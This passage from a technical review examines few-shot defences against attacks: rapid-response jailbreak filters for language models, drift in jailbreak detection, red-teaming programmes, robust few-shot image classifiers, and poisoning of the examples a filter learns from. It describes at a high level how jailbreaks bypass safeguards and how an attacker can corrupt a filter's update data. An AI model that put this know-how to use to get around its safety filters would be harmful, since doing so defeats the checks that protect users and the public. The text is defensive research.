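Peng and colleagues also varied the number of imitations while keeping one observed jailbreak per strategy. With no imitations, attacks got past the fine-tuned filter 12% of the time on average, across the original strategies and the variants. With the full thousand attempts at imitation per strategy, that rate fell to about 1.3%. When there were fewer imitations, they repeated the available prompts to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the prompts rather than the amount of training.

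Most of the other methods gained less from the imitations. Adding them roughly halved the attacks' success rate against text patterns and against the classifier on embeddings. The protective suffix did better than the fine-tuned filter without imitations, but hardly improved when they were added.

The fine-tuned filter also worked better with a stronger writing model. Replacing the weakest model tested, which had 8 billion parameters, with the strongest reduced the attack success rate by about 40%, although the improvement wasn't steady across the models in between. The other defences improved little. The writing model's general ability may matter less than whether it follows the instruction to write jailbreaks and produces varied prompts.

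These results explain why a defence can learn more from one jailbreak than from one attacked image. Pairing an attacked image with a thousand clean ones, as a siamese network does, adds almost no information about the attack. A thousand imitations of a jailbreak can add a lot, because the model that writes them has already learned from huge amounts of text how to express one idea in many ways. The observed jailbreak only has to show which strategy to imitate. The method should therefore work less well for strategies that the writing model can't imitate.

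Huang and colleagues had many more real examples. They took 300 jailbreaks from each of three strategies and generated 3,000 imitations in total, about three per jailbreak. They trained a newer version of Llama Guard until it correctly classified at least 90% of held-out prompts for each strategy. This confirms that the process works with newer models, but it doesn't test whether one example is enough.

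### Variants of old strategies and entirely new ones

The unseen attacks in RapidResponseBench are all variants of strategies that the defender has already observed. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether examples of five of the six strategies would help against the remaining one. Their result therefore applies only to blocking the rest of a family after one member appears, and the first jailbreak from a new family might still succeed.

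Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from red-teamers, people whom a developer invites to attack its system. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated imitations of the earlier half and trained a filter on the imitations. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Peng and some of his colleagues work at Anthropic, so the test wasn't independent.

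This test is more realistic than one that uses variants written for a benchmark, because the later attacks were whatever people tried next. But the filter had the benefit of thousands of earlier prompts, and the same people may have used the same strategies in both halves. Anthropic doesn't report separate results for strategies that first appeared in the second half.

Piet and colleagues studied change over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained the detector every week on new prompts, using its own classifications as labels without anyone checking whether they were correct.

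| Detector | Jailbreaks missed when 1% of harmless prompts raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, an existing filter | 13.1% |
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones, so the defender didn't need to find and report a first example. This worked because most jailbreaks changed slowly. If a new jailbreak is similar enough to an old one for the detector to catch it, retraining can help the detector catch others that differ slightly more. But if the detector labels a completely new strategy as harmless, retraining reinforces the error.

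The collection probably makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Piet and colleagues made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining 76 templates with different harmful requests, sampling the templates according to their popularity on a website. The same template could therefore appear in the training data one week and in the test data the next. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector.

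A developer can also train a filter without waiting for an attack. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic writes rules about what the model may and may not help with, and a language model generates training examples from them. Anthropic reports that the first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. These figures aren't comparable with those from RapidResponseBench, because the attacks and models were different. The two approaches work well together, since rules can provide the initial protection and observed jailbreaks can show where it fails.

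Artificial attacks can supply further examples between real ones. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk, describes a filter that AI agents constantly attack. The developers retrain it on the attacks that succeed and on harmless prompts that it wrongly blocks. They release the retrained filter only if it still catches enough attacks and its false alarms stay within a set limit. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers a later version of Anthropic's filters, warns that relying only on artificial tests can lead developers to overfit to a narrow set of attacks, and recommends that people regularly attack the filters too.

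### Noticing the first jailbreak

Rapid response relies on recognising harmful answers after the model has given them, so the first successful attackers still get harmful answers. Peng and colleagues therefore think it suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs many answers over a long period. They warn that it may not be enough on its own if a single answer could directly cause serious harm.

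Piet and colleagues developed active monitoring, a method for finding new jailbreaks. It starts with prompts that have produced harmful answers. A language model separates the harmful request in each prompt from the text around it, and the system then tries that text with ten other harmful requests. If the answers include at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the text a jailbreak. This works even if the wording looks nothing like earlier jailbreaks, because the test depends on what the text makes the model do.

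Active monitoring was less accurate than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it caught some computer-optimised jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then provide the first example for an update. Active monitoring is designed for universal jailbreaks, which work with many harmful requests, and it can miss a jailbreak that works for only one request.

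Developers also depend on people who look for jailbreaks and report them. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, lists internal red-teamers, outside researchers who are offered rewards, and government institutes in the US and UK that run tests. These testers can find more than a developer would by reviewing user traffic. Anthropic reports that government testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which the company then used to improve its safeguards.

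Anthropic's 2025 report also described offline monitoring, in which larger classifiers review conversations afterwards, which is close to what Peng and colleagues assume. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had since put less emphasis on offline monitoring. It was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 outside researchers were taking part each month. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025. It had also searched private forums and found none, though it acknowledged that it might not have gained access to the right forums.

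A developer can also overlook an entire part of its system, and even a quick update to a filter has no effect where the filter isn't running. In 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had left its human feedback platforms out of the February assessment. The company later raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

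People may disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Somebody has to decide that an example belongs in the training data before a developer can train on it.

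### How quickly developers respond

In its 2025 test, Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to create a new filter and another one to two hours to evaluate it, although deployment could take days. The company expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days, but allowed weeks or months for attacks that would require a new type of defence. It predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

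By February 2026, the prediction about public jailbreaks had held up, since Anthropic knew of none. But the jailbreaks that outside researchers had reported privately took longer to fix than the company had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one. Anthropic doesn't explain the delay, but since training is fast, it probably came from testing and deployment, or from jailbreaks that more training examples couldn't fix.

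Many of the jailbreaks that Anthropic learned about exploited overlapping weaknesses. The company suggests that fixing these weaknesses may also block some jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. This would be a larger benefit than the one Peng and colleagues measured, but the risk report gives no figures for it.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for all users on 12 June 2026. Anthropic then trained a new filter aimed at the reported technique. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

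The case shows that a single report can lead to an effective repair within weeks. It is weaker evidence about a whole family of jailbreaks, because Anthropic gives no success rate for variants and doesn't say how many training examples it used. Anthropic considered the original behaviour borderline, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Both of Anthropic's updates also blocked more harmless requests. In the 2025 test, the share of advanced biology questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The new Fable 5 filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. These false alarms mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles the blocked activity, so WildChat, which consists of general conversations, may not reveal them. Anthropic thinks that adding more harmless biology examples to the training data could reduce the false alarms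 in biology.

Anthropic and several other companies are working on a common scale for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says a jailbreak can get a higher rating if no quick fix is available. RapidResponseBench doesn't cover this case, in which the developer has noticed a dangerous jailbreak but can't yet train a filter to stop it.

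A fast update process also lets attackers influence the filter, because they write the jailbreaks it learns from. Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker who corrupted 1% of the training data could make the updated filter block harmless prompts of a chosen kind or let harmful ones through.

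## What happens when the attacker targets the few-shot learner itself?

An attacker can target a defence that adapts from a few examples by corrupting those examples, such as the jailbreaks that a filter learns from. The attacker can also alter the inputs that the adapted model has to judge, or wait until it has adapted and then design a new attack. Much of the evidence comes from few-shot learners that recognise new kinds of object, which use the same embeddings and prototypes as few-shot defences.

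### Few-shot classifiers are easy to fool

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* tested R2-D2, a method that keeps its embedding fixed and fits only a new final layer to each task. The tasks came from Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and each had five unfamiliar classes with five examples per class. R2-D2 classified 73.0% of clean images correctly, but 0.0% after a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with a budget of 8/255. Two other few-shot learners, including one that uses prototypes, also fell to 0.0%.

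Training on attacked versions of the few examples did not make a fragile network robust. The researchers tried this with MAML, which meta-learns a starting point and then adjusts the whole network, much as MetaAdvDet does. With five examples per class, accuracy under attack rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.3% to 32.5%. With one example, accuracy under attack rose from 0.03% to 0.20%. The robustness therefore had to come from earlier training.

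Adversarial querying provides that training by adding an attack to each practice task:

1. The network adapts to the clean support images.
2. PGD alters the query images to fool the adapted network.
3. Training changes the starting parameters so that the network, once adapted, makes fewer errors on the attacked queries.

If A(θ, S) stands for the parameters after adapting to support set S, the aim is

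$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(A(\theta,S),\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big].$$

This is the adversarial training formula, except that the attacker chooses δ after the network has adapted, as an attacker on a deployed classifier could. Attacking the support images too doubles the number of attacks to compute, and it did not help MAML, whose accuracy under attack was 22.6% with these extra attacks and 23.1% without them.

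With adversarial querying, R2-D2 scored 31.5% under attack and 57.9% on clean images. But a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 20% on a five-way task, whatever the attacker does. With one example per class, R2-D2 scored 20.6% under attack and the prototype classifier 17.7%, so neither did much better than that constant classifier.

### Simpler training, then joint training

Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, did without practice tasks. They gave a network ordinary adversarial training on Mini-ImageNet's 64 training classes, froze its embedding and added new classes from clean examples. To make up for unusual examples, they averaged each one's embedding z with the centres b₁ and b₂ of the two closest familiar classes:

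$$\mu=\frac{z+b_1+b_2}{3}.$$

For example, an unusual photograph of a wolf might lie far from those of other wolves, and the centres of two familiar dog breeds could pull its prototype back towards the other wolves. This method did slightly better than adversarial querying on Mini-ImageNet. With five examples, it was five points better under attack on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, and seven points better on photographs of birds.

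*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* had found that transferring an adversarially trained network worked much less well, with only 25.3% accuracy under attack for R2-D2. Subramanya and Pirsiavash averaged the network's weights over the course of training, which may explain part of the difference. This averaging raised the accuracy under attack of a plain linear classifier from 28.0% to 30.6%. The two papers also used different networks.

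Two attempts to make better use of the few examples failed. Training the final layer on attacked copies of them lowered one-shot accuracy under attack from 19.6% to 18.8%. Sampling many artificial embeddings around the examples lowered five-shot accuracy under attack from 30.6% to 19.5%, perhaps because the artificial points represented only clean images. More training points therefore don't necessarily help, although imitations of a jailbreak greatly improved a language model's filter.

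*Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation*, by Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, combines both kinds of training. One network learns to match queries with prototypes in small practice tasks, while a second learns to tell all the training classes apart. After each step, a third network's weights move 1% of the way towards the average of the other two networks' weights. Later in training, every tenth step also copies the third network's weights back to the first two. The first network tends to split a class into several clusters, some of which overlap with other classes, so even a weak attack can move an image into the wrong class. The second separates the classes more cleanly.

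In the table, rows with the same network come from the same paper. AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD alone.

| Mini-ImageNet, five classes | Network and attack | 1 example: clean / attacked | 5 examples: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary few-shot training | R2-D2, PGD | – | 73.0% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial querying | R2-D2, PGD | 37.9% / 20.6% | 57.9% / 31.5% |
| Adversarial querying | ResNet-18, PGD | 41.5% / 20.5% | 59.3% / 32.2% |
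| Adversarial training with adjusted prototypes | ResNet-18, PGD | 45.0% / 21.4% | 61.3% / 33.4% |
| Adversarial querying | ResNet-12, AutoAttack | 41.9% / 17.8% | 64.5% / 25.7% |
| Joint training | ResNet-12, AutoAttack | 50.3% / 33.7% | 68.8% / 50.5% |
| Always the same answer | Any | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |

Joint training was clearly better than the trivial classifier even with one example. Most of its lead over adversarial querying came from learning all the classes at once, since an earlier method that did only this reached 47.6% with five examples. On CIFAR-FS, combining class learning with similarity learning mattered more. A pair of networks that both learned classes reached 51.2%, a pair that both learned similarity reached 46.3%, and a pair with one of each reached 58.8%.

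These results show that robustness can carry over to new kinds of object, but the attacks used the same norm as in training. Dong and colleagues also tested larger budgets, and joint training still scored 44.1% with five examples when the budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255. A warping attack or a sticker would be a much better test of whether the robustness extends to new attacks.

### Attacks on few-shot detectors and comparison systems

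Few-shot anomaly detectors look for defective products after seeing a few pictures of good ones. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies a detector that divides a picture into 1,024 patches and embeds them with DINOv2, an existing vision network. The detector measures how far each patch is from the closest patch in the reference pictures. A scratch has no close match, so it gets a high anomaly score.

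With four reference pictures, the detector's AUC on MVTec-AD, a collection of industrial images, was 97.5%. Under attack it fell to 25.8%. Guessing gives 50%, so the attacked detector usually ranked good products as more suspicious than defective ones.

Khan and Krawczyk defend the detector without retraining DINOv2. They score eight slightly shifted copies of each picture and take the median score for each patch, because shifting the picture moves the perturbation out of line with the patches. They also train a small network on the reference pictures to turn the embeddings of noisy or attacked patches back into clean embeddings. This raised the AUC under attack to 76.2% with four reference pictures; it was 65.1% with one and 82.6% with eight. On two other collections, the defended detector scored only about 52% with one reference picture.

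Training on attacked copies of the few examples helped here, although it had hardly helped MAML. Each picture supplies up to 1,024 patches, so the small network had far more training examples than pictures. It was also trained on the same type of attack as in the main test.

In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a detector of machine-written text on 32 to 256 labelled texts. During training, a language model rewrites the texts to sound more human, and the detector learns to recognise the rewrites. They then tested the detector on four ready-made attacks, including paraphrasing and translation into German and back. After the attacks, the detector missed an average of 10.0% of the machine-written texts it had caught before. On the hardest dataset, with 32 training texts, it missed 25.2%.

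The 10.0% attack success rate means little without the detector's accuracy, which averaged 93.6%, because a detector that labelled every text machine-written would have an attack success rate of zero. The four attacks don't adjust their rewrites to this detector, so the 10.0% applies to people who use an existing rewriting tool. Someone who could keep testing rewrites against the detector might evade it more often.

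Systems that compare two inputs are vulnerable too. *Beyond Decision Boundaries* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on MarkMatch, which judges whether the same person made two marks on ballot papers. The attack reduced MarkMatch's accuracy from 95.4% to 38.6%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Three signature-checking systems, all at least 97% accurate before the attack, fell to between 32.4% and 50.1%. In a test of randomly transforming the images before comparing them, MarkMatch's accuracy under attack rose only from 36.3% to 48.0%.

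The attack altered both images in each pair, whereas a real attacker often can't change the stored reference. MarkMatch also had no adversarial training. The results therefore show how fragile an ordinary embedding can be, but they don't rule out a robust siamese defence.

### Poisoning the few examples

The attacker may also supply some of the examples that the defender learns from. If f(x) is the embedding of x, a prototype made from K examples is

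$$c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}f(x_i).$$

If an attacker replaces one of K examples and moves its embedding by v, the prototype moves by v/K. Moving one embedding by 3 therefore moves the prototype by 0.3 when there are ten examples, and by the full 3 when there is only one. With a single example, the attacker can put the prototype anywhere an input's embedding can reach.

Attacks on the learner are a serious problem for a defence that learns from the first attack somebody catches, because the attacker chooses what to send first. In the earlier example, with clean inputs around 0 and attacked ones around 1, a single attacked reference at 2 made the detector miss half of the attacks. An attacker could arrange this by sending an exaggerated version of the attack first and then switching to the normal one. If the defender also had nine typical examples at 1, the prototype would lie at 1.1 and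 the detector would miss about 7% of attacks, compared with 5% if all ten examples were typical.

But averaging doesn't limit the damage. If the attacker's example were at 11 instead of 2, the average would again be 2, and the detector would again miss half of the attacks. The median of the ten examples would still be 1.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue et al., 2025) uses a similar idea to obtain a guarantee. For each class, its classifier measures the distances from the test image to the K examples using CLIP's embeddings, discards the M largest and M smallest, and adds up the rest. It then adds the image's distance to a written description of the class, such as "a photo of a dog", with a weight that depends on how far the examples lie from that description. The classifier chooses the class with the lowest total, R.

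Suppose an attacker may replace any T examples, spread over the classes in any way. The prediction ŷ can't change if

$$\overline{R}_{\hat y}(t)<\min_{c\ne\hat y}\underline{R}_{c}(T-t)\qquad\text{for every }t=0,1,\dots,T.$$

The left side is the highest total that t poisoned examples can give the predicted class, and the right side is the lowest total that the remaining T − t examples can give any rival.

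Ignoring the text term, suppose a test image lies at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from three cats and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 from three dogs. Discarding the largest and smallest distances in each class leaves 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for dog. An attacker who replaces one example can raise the cat value to at most 0.5 or lower the dog value to no less than 0.6, so the prediction stays "cat" either way. With ordinary averages, replacing the closest cat with an image at distance 2, the largest possible in this measure, would raise the cat average to 0.93 and change the prediction to "dog", whose average is 0.73.

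Lai and colleagues tested the method on five-way tasks with ten examples per class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose labels no allowed poisoning can change.

| Certified accuracy | No poisoning | 1 poisoned example | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
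| Tiered-ImageNet, earlier method without text | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so one image changes it by two percentage points. The guarantee disappears at five poisoned examples because the attacker could put all of them in one class and control half of that class's examples. With three examples per class, the method can tolerate one poisoned example. With only one example per class, it has nothing to discard, and the theorem can't certify any prediction against even one poisoned example.

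A variant can certify some predictions against more poisoned examples if the attacker can change each one only slightly. On Tiered-ImageNet, it certified 48% of test images against seven poisoned examples, but only for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1 in each. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by less than a tenth of one step on the usual 256-level scale. The variant also took about an hour for ten rounds of testing, compared with less than six seconds for the basic method.

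The guarantee covers changes to the stored examples, but an attacker could still alter the test image. The guarantee also depends on how many examples are corrupted, even if a single attacker corrupts them all. If one attacker reports most of the examples of a new attack, discarding extreme values won't help, so a defender would need examples from several independent sources. A written description can help the classifier recognize a dog because CLIP has already learned what dogs look like, but a new attack may have no reliable description.

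### When the attacker moves again

Many tests of few-shot defences use attacked images that researchers made before the defence adapted. Let θ′ be the model's parameters after adaptation and δ_old a change that fooled the old model within the budget ε. For any input x with label y,

$$L(\theta',\,x+\delta_{\text{old}},\,y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta',\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

A test on stored images measures the left side, but an attacker who knows the adapted model can aim for the right side. The two can differ greatly. In the worked example with 10,000 dimensions, the repaired classifier was immune to the old attack but failed on half of all inputs under a weaker new one. MetaAdvDet's white-box test used images designed to fool the network before it adapted, whereas SimCat's adaptive test used attacks on the fitted detector.

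Testing an attack on the finished system can still be misleading if the attack has the wrong aim. Zhao and colleagues tried several attacks on MarkMatch. An attack that estimated its direction from repeated queries left accuracy at 91.9%, an adapted gradient attack left it at 66.0%, and the attack they designed for comparison systems left it at 38.6%. Someone who ran only the first attack might have concluded that the undefended system was robust.

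Khan and Krawczyk tested an attacker who knew their defence and accounted for its random shifts and the small network that cleans the embeddings. On MVTec-AD with four reference pictures, the AUC fell from 76.2% under the ordinary attack to 67.1% under the informed one, still far above the undefended detector's 25.8%. On VisA, another industrial dataset, the informed attack was slightly weaker than the ordinary one, leaving an AUC of 62.5% rather than 61.8%. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so the informed attack was probably not as strong as it could be. For each dataset, the lower AUC is therefore the better estimate of the defence's performance against an informed attacker, though it may still be too high.

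Published defences have a poor record against attacks designed specifically for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented them all, even though the developers of each had tried to test it against adaptive attacks. They had to tailor each attack to the defence, so withstanding a standard set of attacks isn't enough to show that a new kind of defence works.

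Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defences that adjust the input or the network for each new image. None was significantly more robust than a fixed model, and some weakened the underlying model, despite the extra computation. The results show that adaptation alone doesn't protect a model, because an attacker can take it into account. They don't directly refute few-shot defence, because the defences tested adapt without labelled examples of an attack.

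Tests on stored attacks still have some value, because many attackers copy published attacks, and blocking those copies may stop most of them. Against attackers who respond to the defence, the most promising remedy is to anticipate their next move during training, as adversarial querying does. A few-shot detector could compute fresh attacks on the adapted network in every practice task, instead of using stored ones. The underlying difficulty would remain, because robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, as Tramèr proved.

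### A fair test

A test of a few-shot defence could follow these steps:

1. Hold out whole families of attack. If Carlini and Wagner's attack is in the training data, its extension EAD shouldn't count as new. Warping would be a better choice if all the training attacks change individual pixels.
2. Let the model adapt, then attack the adapted model. The attacker should know its parameters, its stored examples and how any random steps work. Run several attacks, and count an input as safe only if all of them fail. If the defence continues to adapt, the attacker should be able to respond each time.
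3. Report trivial baselines, such as a classifier that always gives the same answer or a detector that never raises an alarm. Include the same model with no examples of the new attack, and report accuracy on clean inputs and old attacks.
4. Vary the number of examples, for instance 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and repeat each test with many random choices of example. If one-shot results have a standard deviation of ten points, the average of three runs has a standard error of about six points, and the average of 30 runs has one of about two. Report the worst runs as well, since a defender with one example can't choose a better one.
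5. Repeat the test with one example that the attacker has chosen. In the one-shot case, this means the attacker supplies everything the defence learns about the new attack.
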